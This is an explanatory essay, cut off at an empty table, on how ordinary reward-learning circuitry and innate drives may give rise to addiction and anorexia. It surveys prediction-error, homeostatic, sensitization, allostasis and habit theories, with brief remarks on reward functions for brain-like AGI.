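# Addiction and anorexia as unforeseen products of normal reward circuitry, and what they suggest about brain-like AGI

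## What are innate drives, and how do they become adult motivations?

An innate drive is a tendency of the brain to treat some states as good or bad before any learning. Common examples are hunger, thirst, pain and the wish for company. A newborn has these drives but lacks adult motivations, such as wanting to finish a degree or pay off a loan. Those motivations are learned, and they grow out of the drives through years of experience.

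For most people, innate drives develop into adult motivations that work well enough. Hunger, for example, leads to habits of shopping, cooking and earning a wage, which keep the person alive. Addiction and anorexia nervosa are puzzling because drives that normally protect a person seem to have contributed to a motivation that can kill them. Addiction is persistent use of a drug, or pursuit of an activity, that the person finds hard to stop despite serious harm. Anorexia nervosa is an eating disorder in which a person persistently restricts food, reaches a dangerously low weight and usually fears gaining weight.

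One account of addiction and anorexia claims that the drives behind them are ordinary, that the environment in which a person learns strongly affects the outcome, and that nobody could have predicted that outcome from the drives alone. Each claim could be false even if the other two are true. The first would be false if the disorders came from a defect present from birth, and the second if the same people fell ill in every environment. A good enough theory of how drives turn into wants might have let someone predict the disorders, so the third claim depends on how that process works.

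### Drives and the body's set levels

In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) count pain, hunger, thirst, itch, nausea, bitter tastes, loneliness and embarrassment among the built-in aversions. By stimulating particular groups of neurons in rodents, experimenters can bring on thirst, itch, nausea or something like the experience of social isolation. Doctors who stimulated the same deep brain regions in human patients have recorded sudden despair, shame and extreme generosity. These results show that a small group of cells can set off a feeling, but not how much of an adult's shame or loneliness those cells account for.

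Many drives serve a homeostatic system, a mechanism that keeps a bodily quantity, such as temperature or stored energy, near a set level. The hypothalamus, a small structure at the base of the brain, does much of the monitoring. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes how one part of the hypothalamus responds to hormones in the blood: leptin, which reflects the body's fat; insulin, which reflects its carbohydrate; and ghrelin, which rises with hunger. The same part contains the AgRP neurons, which become active when energy runs short. According to the review *Lateral hypothalamus and eating* (2025), animals seek food and eat more when researchers switch these neurons on with light, and eat less when the neurons are silenced.

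None of these drives rewards survival itself. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, a reward for surviving or reproducing would arrive far too late to teach an animal anything. Natural selection instead produced rewards for intermediate things such as food, warmth, play and exploration. Animals that satisfied these drives tended to survive in the conditions under which the drives evolved, but a change of surroundings can break that correlation.

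The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls functions such as breathing and swallowing. Its upper part, the midbrain, contains most of the neurons that release dopamine, a chemical that alters how other neurons respond and how their connections change. The striatum lies beneath the cortex, receives much of that dopamine and helps to select actions. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, handles perception, language and planning. The hypothalamus directly influences this system. Keramati and Gutkin report that leptin and insulin dampen the activity of dopamine neurons while ghrelin increases it, so the state of the body affects the signals from which the rest of the brain learns.

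### Learning from prediction errors

Leon Kamin's experiments with rats in the 1960s disproved early learning researchers' assumption that an animal connects a cue with a reward whenever the two occur close together in time, as *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts. Kamin trained rats on one cue until they had nothing more to learn about it. He then presented a new cue alongside the old one, with the same outcome as before. The rats learned almost nothing about the new cue, even though it appeared with the outcome every time, because the outcome no longer surprised them. Psychologists call this effect blocking.

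Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned the idea into a formula in the 1970s. Its simplest version has two lines:

*prediction error = reward received − expected value*

*new value = old value + learning rate × prediction error*

Suppose a cue reliably comes before a reward of 10. The cue starts with a value of 0, and the learning rate is 0.5, so each experience closes half of the remaining gap between the cue's value and the reward.

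| Experience | Value before | Prediction error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 8.75 |

After ten experiences the value stands at about 9.99 and the error has all but vanished. The reward keeps coming, but it no longer changes anything. If the reward fails to appear after the third experience, the error is −8.75 and the value drops to 4.375. Blocking follows from the same arithmetic. When Kamin added his new cue, the old one already predicted the full reward, so the error was zero and the new cue had nothing to gain. (A drug that raises dopamine directly may interfere with this natural stopping point.)

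In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much as the formula requires. Between 55 and 80 percent of the neurons recorded fired faster when a reward, or a cue that predicted one, came unexpectedly. They fired more slowly when an expected reward failed to arrive, and their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived on time. Later work provided causal evidence. Dudhabhate and Costa highlight an experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, who used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats under blocking conditions. The activation substituted for surprise, and the rats learned about a cue that would otherwise have taught them nothing.

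The textbook picture has exceptions. Dopamine neurons differ depending on where they send signals, and many do not track reward errors at all. The neurons that run from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, fit the picture best. Even there, dopamine release rises as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, which a pure error signal should not do. Some theorists explain this rise by supposing that value increases ever more steeply near the goal. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) adds evidence that dopamine also responds to surprises that involve no reward, so it may help an animal learn the layout of the world as well as what is worth having.

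The assumption of a fixed learning rate is harder to defend. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a short tone. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and the other waited 600. Both groups needed about the same total time to learn, although a fixed amount of learning per pairing would have put the group with 50 pairings an hour far ahead of the group with six. The mice with short waits took 94 trials on average to show that they had learned, and the mice with long waits took about nine. The dopamine response to the tone scaled in the same way, appearing after 36 trials in the first group and fewer than four in the second. Burke and colleagues favour a different model, in which a reward prompts the brain to look back for cues that came before it. Their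 result counts against the calculations in the table above, but their model keeps the broader point that a cue gains its pull from its connection with reward.

### Where the reward comes from

The learning rule takes the number 10 as given. Something in the brain has to produce it, and the right number depends on the state of the body, since food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a full one. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that an outcome is rewarding to the extent that it reduces a bodily need. Keramati and Gutkin revived the proposal in mathematical form and joined it to the learning rule, under the name of homeostatic reinforcement learning. In their theory the drive is the distance between the body's present state and its set level, and reward is the fall in that distance:

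*reward = distance before − distance after*

Take an energy store with a set level of 100 and a meal worth 15 units.

| Level before | Distance before | Level after | Distance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 95 | 5 | +15 |
| 95 | 5 | 110 | 10 | −5 |
| 100 | 0 | 115 | 15 | −15 |

The same meal rewards an animal at level 80 and punishes it at level 95, because at 95 the meal pushes the animal past its set level. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the rule to salt and likewise treats an outcome as a punishment when the animal is already at the set level.

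Food is more rewarding to a hungrier animal, but if the drive simply equaled the distance, a meal of 15 would earn the same +15 at level 60 as at level 80. Keramati and Gutkin therefore let the drive grow faster than the distance. If it grows with the square of the distance, the meal earns 375 at level 80 (400 − 25) and 975 at level 60 (1,600 − 625). With several bodily quantities, a suitable choice of curve also makes a severe shortage of one reduce the reward from the others, as when hungry animals lose interest in sex.

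Keramati and Gutkin prove from these definitions that, if an agent gives less weight to more distant rewards, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the body closest to its set levels. On this theory, an agent that pursued only reward would look after itself. This makes addiction and anorexia more puzzling, because anyone who accepts the theory must say which of its assumptions has failed.

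The proof assumes that the brain knows what a meal will do for the body, which looks doubtful even in healthy animals because digestion is slow and dopamine neurons respond to food at once. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the benefit from taste and smell, and that reward follows this estimate. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals could peck a yellow key for water. Animals that received the water by mouth soon learned to use the key. Animals that received the same amount through a tube into the stomach never did, although the water relieved their thirst just as well. The estimate can also be too high. Animals will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but supplies no energy.

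Very palatable food may cause overeating through a related gap. Keramati and Gutkin modeled this by adding a fixed bonus to the reward from such food, independent of need. They chose the bonus to fit evidence that rich food stimulates the brain's reward circuits after the body's needs are met. With a bonus of 8, the reward for the meal at level 95 rises from −5 to 3, so the animal keeps eating. In their simulations, agents with ordinary food settled at the set level, while agents with the tastier food settled above it. The simulations show only that such a bonus would be enough to produce overeating.

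Some dispute that the body has set levels. They argue that weight and similar quantities settle where opposing influences balance, as the level of a lake does. Keramati and Gutkin reply that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. That may be true of their equations, but the rival view still raises the question of how far a "set" level shifts when circumstances change.

### How money comes to matter

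Hull's original theory could not say why people work for money. A coin relieves neither hunger nor thirst. The answer lies in an extension of the learning rule that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, temporal difference learning. In it the agent learns a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from any given situation, with later rewards counting for less. The prediction error now includes the value of the situation the agent has just reached:

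*prediction error = reward + discount × value of the new situation − value of the old situation*

Suppose a coin always leads, one step later, to a meal worth 10, and each step of delay reduces the value by 10%. The coin's value starts at 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, it rises to 4.5, then 6.75, then 7.875, and levels off at 9. A job that leads to the coin one step later then comes to be worth 8.1, even if no food ever appears at the workplace. Pavlov had already seen this effect in animals, when a cue paired with an already meaningful cue took on some of its power. In a human life, the chain can run from a teacher's praise to school marks, qualifications and wages, with each link getting its value from the next.

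This has two consequences for the account of addiction and anorexia. First, the hunger drive contains no reference to coins, so whether a person comes to care about coins, cattle or exam results depends on which of them predicted reward where that person grew up. Second, a learned motivation can outlast the need that first gave it value. A person who has just eaten still wants money, because money predicts many different rewards, including next week's meals and other people's regard.

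Learned cues also act on the body directly. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin reanalyse, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive signal. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared, because the animals learned to warm themselves in advance. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. The learned response had helped keep their temperature stable while the surroundings stayed the same, but it pushed their temperature away from its set level when the surroundings changed.

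### Byrnes's two subsystems

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, has combined these pieces into a model of the whole brain. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem is mainly the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, and makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume. He thinks its signals have no practical use at first and become useful only through experience. Its learning rules and large-scale wiring are nonetheless innate. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth, runs reflexes and supplies the rewards. In mice, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird connects directly to one that makes the animal run.

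This division makes it hard to explain how innate drives can respond to learned concepts. The Asterisk essay gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague. The innate circuits behind shame cannot contain the concept "admired colleague", because the scientist learned it, and genes could not have specified in advance which neurons would encode it. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors link the two. Each one learns to predict a particular innate reaction, such as salivating, flinching or crying, from whatever the cortex is representing at the time. When a person considers a plan, the assessors predict how the body will react, and the hypothalamus and brainstem weigh those predictions. A plan that promises a large meal is therefore more appealing when the person is hungry than when they are full.

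In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes also argues that people generally want the things that came to predict reward, and want the reward signal itself only weakly if at all. A child learns that eating candy predicts a certain reward. Years later, the same person may learn from a textbook that certain neural signals predict it too. Candy already predicts the reward by then, so no prediction error remains and the textbook knowledge creates no new craving. This is the same effect as Kamin's blocking. If Byrnes is right, the order in which people encounter things helps determine what they want, and two people with identical drives could end up with different motivations.

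Chen and Macosko adopt the model's division and offer indirect evidence for it from recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort its neurons into thousands of types. Most of the variety is in the hypothalamus, the brainstem and neighbouring deep regions, while the cortex and cerebellum repeat a smaller number of types many times. This is what one would expect if the deep regions contained many special-purpose circuits and the cortex ran a general learning procedure. But a count of cell types doesn't show what the cells compute, and Chen and Macosko did not arrive at the idea independently, since they credit Byrnes with it.

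Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, and hold that it contains specialised modules shaped by natural selection. Byrnes defends the claim by citing studies of newborns, whose movements seem to depend on regions below the cortex. But he concedes that evidence from infants is hard to interpret, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn.

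The other half of the division is also open to question. Byrnes allows the hypothalamus only simple adjustments, such as a circuit that makes a mouse more aggressive the more fights it has won. But AgRP neurons become less active when an animal sees a cue it has learned to associate with food, and *Lateral hypothalamus and eating* says that a neighbouring part of the hypothalamus supports that learning. Linking an arbitrary cue to food is much more complex than keeping count of fights won. The model could still be right if the link forms in the cortex or striatum and the hypothalamus only passes it on. Petrovich (2018), in *Lateral Hypothalamus as a Motivation-Cognition Interface in the Control of Feeding Behavior*, found that the experiments done by then could not settle this. As for the Thought Assessors, the *Asterisk* essay, which is sympathetic to Byrnes, describes his theory as far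 from validated in its details.

Byrnes's boldest claim is that every human desire, including compassion and the love of justice, comes directly or indirectly from innate drives. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* supports this claim with a thought experiment about MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from reward. If its reward were always zero, it would act at random forever and never take up a cause. This is a fair point about programs of this type, but whether it applies to people depends on whether the brain is the same type of system, which his critics doubt. The account of addiction and anorexia requires a weaker claim, that learned wants grow out of innate evaluations. The border between the two need not fall exactly where Byrnes draws it.

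### Brain-like AGI

Byrnes developed the model with brain-like AGI in mind. This is his term for a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that could do any intellectual work people can do, and that would learn and choose by principles similar to the brain's. Its designers would have to write its reward function, the rule that scores each moment as good or bad for the learning agent. In humans, the innate drives together play that role. Programmers could base the reward function on anything they liked, from a company's bank balance to a measure of human approval. The machine would learn a value function from those scores and use it to choose its plans, so the motivations it acted on, like a person's, would be learned rather than written by anyone. Byrnes distinguishes such a machine from today's large language models, which he thinks owe most of their abilities to imitating human text.

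## How does normal reward learning produce addiction?

In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, implanted an electrode in a rat's brain and let the rat wander around an open enclosure. He could press a handheld button to deliver a quarter-second burst of current. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last burst. Olds and Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, then let rats stimulate their own brains by stepping on a pedal, and counted how often the rats did so. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954), they reported that this stimulation acted as a reward in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, and at other sites.

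The result was hard to reconcile with Clark Hull's theory that an outcome rewards an animal by reducing a bodily need, since the current supplied no food, water or warmth. Olds later wrote that animals work to turn on stimulation in many brain regions, as well as to turn off discomfort. This stimulation also releases dopamine, and researchers long assumed that it worked by causing pleasure. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish (2021) recalls early evidence against that assumption. The sites that human patients most wanted to stimulate were not always the ones they described as most pleasant.

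### How drugs raise dopamine

Every drug that people or animals reliably take voluntarily resembles some chemical that the brain already uses. The main classes raise dopamine in different ways. Neurons normally take dopamine back up after releasing it. Cocaine blocks this reuptake, so dopamine builds up between cells. Amphetamine makes the neurons release stored dopamine. Nicotine activates receptors for another chemical messenger, acetylcholine, including some in the part of the midbrain where dopamine neurons begin. Heroin, morphine and oxycodone activate the receptors for the body's own opioids. In the midbrain, this quiets cells that normally inhibit the dopamine neurons. Alcohol acts on several kinds of receptor, and how it raises dopamine is less clear.

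Cocaine and nicotine affect dopamine differently, which matters for the theories below. Nicotine strengthens the brief bursts of dopamine that seem to carry the reward prediction error. Cocaine raises the amount of dopamine outside the cells, but the excess dopamine activates receptors that slow the firing of dopamine neurons.

### A prediction error that cannot reach zero

Ordinary reward learning stops once the brain fully expects the reward. David Redish, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, asked what would happen if a drug produced dopamine regardless of what the brain expected. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), he added a surge, D, to the error and set a minimum below which the error could not fall. Without the terms for delay and later states, his rule is:

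*prediction error = the larger of (reward − expected value + D) and D*

Suppose a drug gives an ordinary reward of 10 and a surge of 4, and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Dose | Value before | Error without the surge | Error with the surge | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 10.5 | −0.5 | 4 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 12.5 | −2.5 | 4 | 14.5 |
| 5 | 14.5 | −4.5 | 4 | 16.5 |

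At the third dose, the agent already expects more than the reward it gets, so the error would normally be slightly negative. The surge keeps the error at 4, so the value rises by 2 with that dose and every dose after it. A natural reward worth 20 looks twice as good as the drug at the start, but the drug's value passes it at the seventh dose. The learning rule is still working normally, and the agent responds to the drug as it would to any outcome that kept turning out better than expected.

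In Redish's own simulations the surge was small, 0.025 compared with a reward of 1. The ordinary reward explained why the agent first took the drug, and the surge explained why it later chose the drug over better options. The agent still often chose an alternative if the reward for it was large enough, as people do when researchers offer them money instead of cocaine. It also took less of the drug as the price rose, but its drug use fell only about half as steeply as its use of natural rewards did. The model implies that this sensitivity to price weakens with experience, so a treatment that pays people to abstain should work best early.

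Redish thought it "highly unlikely" that the value of a drug grows without limit. The brain adapts to repeated doses, so he tried a version in which each dose reduced the effect of all dopamine by 1 percent. The value then stayed finite, and with the numbers in the table it would level off a little above 200, still about twenty times the ordinary reward. The rule is simple enough that Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir adapted it for a program that plays the video game Snake in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2018).

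### How the model fared

Redish derived several testable predictions. The first was that, after training, a drug should produce dopamine both at the cue and when the dose arrives, whereas a natural reward produces it only at the cue. Experiments with cocaine in rats have found both dopamine surges, although a later experiment traced them to different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a separation that the model does not include.

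The second prediction concerned Kamin's blocking, which depends on an error of zero. If cocaine always adds a surge of 4, the error is never zero, and a new cue should gain value even when an old cue already predicts the drug. *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus* (Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler, 2007) tested this in rats that gave themselves cocaine. The rats showed blocking, just as they would with food.

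This result rules out the simplest form of the model, in which every animal learns from every dose of cocaine that things went better than expected, but it does not rule out the idea behind the model. In Steinberg's experiment, dopamine bursts triggered with light overcame blocking, which shows that a burst at the right moment can do what Redish supposed. Cocaine may not produce that kind of burst. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014) make this argument in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, pointing out that cocaine slows the firing of dopamine neurons. Their argument also counts against Redish's model as he wrote it, because he built it on assumptions about cocaine.

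Jaffe and colleagues repeated the test with nicotine, which does increase the bursts. They gave 134 rats either food or nicotine together with a light or a tone, added a second cue, and then measured how much the rats would press a lever just to make the second cue appear. A score of 0.5 meant no preference for that lever. Among the rats that received food, those whose first cue already predicted food scored 0.59 and the others 0.69, so the first cue blocked learning about the second. Among the rats that received nicotine, the corresponding scores were 0.57 and 0.55, so the first cue made no difference.

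This result does little to support the model because both nicotine scores are so low. Neither group had clearly learned anything about the second cue, and an animal that learns nothing can't show whether blocking has occurred. Better evidence comes from the quarter of the rats that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue. They scored 0.74 for the second cue, against 0.50 for the quarter that had responded least. Strong responders to food showed no such advantage. According to Redish, his model predicts this pattern for the minority of animals that are prone to addiction. However, the top quarter contained only seven rats, and the researchers picked them out after the experiment.

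Two other results fit the same pattern. Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose on the other. Under Redish's model, the remaining lever should have kept gaining value because any dose adds a dopamine surge, but the data did not fit this prediction. When Serge Ahmed's laboratory let rats choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, most reliably chose the sweet water.

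The preference for saccharin surprised people because rats will work harder for cocaine. In a progressive ratio test, each reward requires more lever presses than the last, for example one, then two, four and eight, until the animal gives up, and rats go further for cocaine than for saccharin. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* attributes this to cocaine being a stimulant, so that a rat with several doses in its blood presses more in general. When the experimenters imposed a ten-minute wait after each reward to let the stimulant effect wear off, the number of presses rats would make for cocaine fell to about the number they would make for sweet water. Redish instead suggests that choosing between rewards and working for a single reward engage different decision systems. A minority of rats choose cocaine even when sweet water is available, and these rats will also cross an electrified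 floor to reach it.

So the model may describe some individuals, but it is wrong about the majority. Its record is also evidence about whether anyone could have predicted addiction from the drives and the learning rule. Redish could work out from the rule alone that an animal would overvalue a substance that acts directly on the error signal. But he already knew that cocaine was addictive, and the first results mostly contradicted his predictions about things nobody had yet observed.

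### Wanting without liking

In Redish's model, dopamine is a learning signal that changes what the animal will do next time. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge, psychologists at the University of Michigan, think dopamine also acts immediately, by making a cue attractive when the animal encounters it. They call this attraction "wanting" and distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure a reward gives.

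The distinction came from an experiment whose results surprised Berridge and his colleagues. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can gauge their pleasure from their faces rather than from their willingness to work. The team destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the striatum of some rats. These rats no longer ate or drank voluntarily, and they pursued no other reward. Yet when the experimenters put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as often as healthy rats. They could also learn to dislike a taste they had enjoyed. In the opposite experiment, stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food more but did not increase their signs of enjoyment.

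Many effects of a drug weaken with use, which is called tolerance, but some grow stronger, especially when there are gaps between doses. This strengthening is called sensitization, and in rats and people it can last for months or years after the last dose. Robinson and Berridge (1993) argued that if repeated doses sensitize the dopamine system, and dopamine produces wanting rather than liking, a person could come to want a drug more and more while enjoying it no more than before, or less. They stress that this happens only in vulnerable people, and that many users never become sensitized.

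The sensitization theory explains relapse better than Redish's model. In standard prediction-error learning, a cue loses its value when the reward stops coming, so a few months without the drug should weaken the cue's effect. Redish acknowledged that this poorly describes what happens. According to the sensitization theory, the change in the dopamine system outlasts the drug use, so a familiar street corner can trigger a strong urge in someone who feels well and has not used for a year. Stress or excitement can strengthen the urge immediately, without new learning.

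An experiment with cocaine users, described in Robinson and Berridge (2024), *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, is among the best human evidence. Volunteers could press one button for a very small dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose was too small to change their heart rate or produce any feeling they could report. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they had pressed them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. This shows that people can work for a drug without conscious pleasure or even a conscious wish for it. It does not favour the wanting account over Redish's, though, because a small surge that strengthened the action each time would have the same result.

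The main objection is that heroin and other opioids may not release much dopamine in people. Most of the early evidence for sensitization came from cocaine and amphetamine. In two studies, researchers gave heroin or a similar opioid to people who had used heroin for about ten years, and looked for dopamine release with PET scans. The scans used a radioactive tracer that competes with dopamine for the same receptors, so a drop in bound tracer means a rise in dopamine. The researchers saw no drop, even though a 50-milligram dose of heroin produced a euphoric high.

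Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that the scans are insensitive and that those two studies tested volunteers too soon after their last dose. Dopamine must rise about fivefold to reduce the bound tracer by 10 percent. Morphine reduced it by 8 or 9 percent in former opioid users who were not dependent. Critics had called that reduction very small, but it would mean a large release. The volunteers in the two negative studies were taking methadone, a long-acting opioid, and had received their last dose only 24 hours before. In animals, tolerance hides the sensitized response during the first days after drug use.

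The reply shows that the heroin scans don't refute the theory, but there is still little positive evidence in people. Robinson and Berridge accept that nobody has yet observed heroin raising dopamine in a human brain, and in another study a different opioid seemed, if anything, to lower it. The appeal to timing is reasonable given the animal work, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a weak dopamine response soon after drug use can now be attributed to tolerance. A convincing test would follow the same people through several weeks of abstinence and check whether the response grows.

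### Withdrawal and a shifted set level

An older theory explains addiction by how bad people feel when a drug wears off. In 1974 Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed that the brain counters any strong feeling with an opposing one that brings it back towards neutral. In their theory, the first reaction to a drug stays the same from dose to dose, but the opposing reaction grows stronger and lasts longer. Suppose the drug lifts a person's mood by 10 and the opposing reaction lowers it by 3. The person feels a high of 7, then a low of 3 when the drug wears off. If the opposing reaction grows to 9, the high shrinks to 1 and the low deepens to 9, so the person now takes the drug mainly to escape the low.

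George Koob and Michel Le Moal developed this into a theory of the brain. They attributed the initial pleasure to dopamine and opioid systems, and the opposing reaction to stress chemicals in and around the amygdala, a region involved in fear. They proposed that with heavy use the opposing reaction never fully fades before the next dose, so baseline mood drifts downward, a process they call allostasis. Keramati and Gutkin's theory defines reward relative to a set level. Allostasis adds the possibility that drug use moves that level, so that a person needs the drug to feel what used to be normal.

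Some of the evidence comes from a refinement of Olds and Milner's method that finds the weakest current a rat will still work for. A rise in this threshold suggests that rewards of every sort have become less effective. In *Persistent Anhedonia After Intermittent Long-Access Nicotine Self-Administration in Rats*, rats could give themselves nicotine for 23 hours at a time, three times a week. Stopping the nicotine had no effect on the threshold for the first four weeks, but raised it significantly in weeks five and seven. A drug that blocks nicotine's receptors also raised it. The theory predicts this slow onset, since the opposing reaction should need many doses to build up.

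Rats also seem to regulate the amount of a drug in their bodies. If each lever press delivers less cocaine, they press more often and keep the total roughly steady. This may explain why the rats in Marks's experiment did not behave as Redish's model required. Redish suggests that non-addicted animals take cocaine up to a comfortable level and stop, and that something else happens in the minority that lose control. Dezfouli and colleagues (2009) combined the two approaches by adding to Redish's model a reward threshold that rises with long exposure.

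Robinson and Berridge point out that relieving a person's distress often doesn't end the addiction, which suggests that escaping distress isn't the main reason people take drugs. Many people get through detoxification and withdrawal, then start using again months later. Cocaine is highly addictive, yet a study that followed users for 28 days after they stopped found only modest and fairly brief withdrawal symptoms. Some heavy drinkers still enjoy alcohol and have little withdrawal to escape.

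Defenders of allostasis answer that they mean more than acute withdrawal. The shifted set level can outlast the shaking and sweating, and the person may feel flat or easily upset for a long time. This would explain some late relapses, though hardly those of people who say they felt fine. Opioid withdrawal also strengthens the brain's response to drug cues, so Robinson and Berridge argue that it may lead to drug use by increasing wanting, whether or not the person is trying to feel better.

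### From goal to habit

A person may also take a drug out of habit, because they have taken it many times in the same circumstances. Psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed actions. In a goal-directed action, the animal considers what the action will bring and how much it wants that outcome now. In a habit, the situation triggers the action directly, and the animal no longer considers the outcome.

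Goal-directed actions and habits look the same from outside, so researchers use a devaluation test to tell them apart. They train a rat to press a lever for food and then, away from the lever, make the food unappealing by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea. Rats with little training usually stop pressing, which indicates that they were acting with a goal in mind, while rats with extensive training usually keep pressing out of habit. Cocaine, amphetamine and alcohol appear to speed up this change, which led Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins to propose in 2005 that addiction is a shift from goal-directed use to habit.

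*How cocaine addiction can change the brain*, from Science in the Classroom, reprints the main human test, first published in *Science* in 2016. Researchers compared 72 people dependent on cocaine with 53 people who had no history of drug or alcohol abuse. The volunteers learned which actions earned points towards money and which prevented an unpleasant electric shock. The researchers then made some of the outcomes worthless. After long training for reward, the cocaine users got better at the task but kept responding even when it no longer achieved anything. Long training to avoid shocks did not have this effect on them.

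The experiment used points and money, so it suggests that the users formed habits easily in general, not just with cocaine. It can't show that cocaine caused this, because all 72 were already dependent, and people who form habits easily may be more likely to become dependent.

The stronger objection to the theory is that people with addictions are often resourceful. Someone who robs a shop to pay for drugs, an example Redish gives, has to plan rather than repeat a well-practised movement. Craving is also evidence against the theory, because a person who craves something has an outcome in mind. In *Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine*, rats took cocaine for almost six hours a day over three weeks before the experimenters paired it with nausea. Even the rats' later behaviour showed signs of both habit and goal-directed choice.

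A defender of the habit theory can reply that it needs to explain only part of the sequence of getting and taking a drug. A smoker may plan a trip to the shop and then light the third cigarette of the evening without deciding to. This is plausible, and it fits the common report of relapse without craving. But it leaves unexplained the effort people make to get a drug, which causes much of the harm of addiction.

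### Gambling disorder

Gambling disorder is an addiction that usually develops without a drug, so there is no chemical surge that learning fails to cancel. The exceptions are people who begin gambling heavily because of a medicine that acts on dopamine. If ordinary rewards can produce something so similar to drug addiction, part of the explanation must be how the rewards arrive.

A slot machine that pays 10 on one play in ten returns an average of 1 per play. Even a player who has learned this exactly gets a prediction error of +9 at every win and −1 at every loss. These errors average out to zero over time but never disappear, whereas the errors for a meal that comes reliably do. The player also finds it hard to notice when the machine has stopped paying, because a working machine has about a 12 percent chance of producing only losses in any twenty plays.

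The brain may also learn more from wins than from losses. Dopamine neurons fire much faster after a surprise reward, but they can slow down only a little when an expected reward doesn't come, because their normal rate is already low. If each loss therefore changes the learned value of a play half as much as it should, that value settles at about 1.8 instead of 1, and a ticket that costs 1.5 seems worth buying. This calculation shows only that normal learning could produce such a bias. The bias would affect everyone who plays, but most people who gamble do not develop the disorder.

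Redish argues that models based on uncertainty alone don't account for many traits of gamblers. Many gamblers had a large win in the past, and they tend to be superstitious about their play, explain away their losses and believe that they can influence chance events. In 2007 he and his colleagues built a model in which the agent has to identify what kind of situation it is in and estimate that situation's value. A win raised the value of the situation, but after a loss the agent decided that the situation had been a different kind, as a gambler might decide that the machine was cold or the dealer was new. The losses therefore didn't erase the value built up by the wins. The simulated agents were especially susceptible to surprising wins and near misses.

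A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as when two matching symbols land on the line and the third stops just above it. On a slot machine, it carries no information about the next play. In 2009, Luke Clark and colleagues scanned healthy volunteers as they played a simplified slot machine. The volunteers found near misses more unpleasant than clear losses, but when they had picked the symbol themselves, near misses made them keener to keep playing. Near misses also activated parts of the striatum that responded to wins. The volunteers had taken no drug and had no disorder, yet their responses resembled the separation of wanting from liking.

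Imaging of people with gambling disorder is less consistent. In some studies their striatum responds less to money than other people's, which fits a shifted set level. In others it responds more, which fits sensitization better. The studies use different tasks, and the results depend on whether people are scanned while expecting money or while receiving it. Scanning someone who has gambled for years also cannot show whether an unusual response came before the gambling.

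### What each account explains

Addiction often includes a sincere wish to stop, which none of these accounts fully explains. Part of the answer is the ordinary way in which people and animals discount the future. The value they give to a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that, roughly as:

*present value = reward ÷ (1 + k × delay)*

For example, a person with a discount rate k of 0.5 per day might value a cigarette at 10 and a health benefit at 25, with the benefit arriving ten days after they refuse the cigarette. Ten days before the choice, the cigarette is worth about 1.7 to them and the benefit about 2.3, so they sincerely resolve to refuse. When the cigarette is in their hand, it is worth 10 and the benefit only about 4.2, so they smoke it. Redish notes that people with addictions discount the future unusually fast, and that imagining future events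 in detail can slow this discounting and reduce drug use. Researchers don't yet know whether the reduction in drug use depends on the slower discounting.

| Account | What it explains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
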